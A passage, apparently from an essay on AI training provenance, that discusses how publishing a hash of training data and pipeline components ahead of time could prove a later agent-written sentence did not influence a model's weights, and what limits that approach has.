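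Dates avoid much of this difficulty, because data fixed before a sentence was written cannot derive from it. Suppose the provider publishes the hash of D on 1 March, before A's agent writes its sentence, and finishes training in June. A complete proof of training would then show that the sentence did not influence the new weights, directly or through a paraphrase, provided that the reinforcement-learning prompts, reward models and training code were also fixed by 1 March and no new human ratings were collected afterwards. Reinforcement learning could still generate new answers, since they would come only from material fixed by that date.

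Few providers would want to give up fresh ratings during post-training, and nobody can yet produce such a proof for a large model. The method also doesn't cover text that A's agent wrote before 1 March. For that text, B would still depend on the provider's labels and on the provider's honesty about who wrote what.
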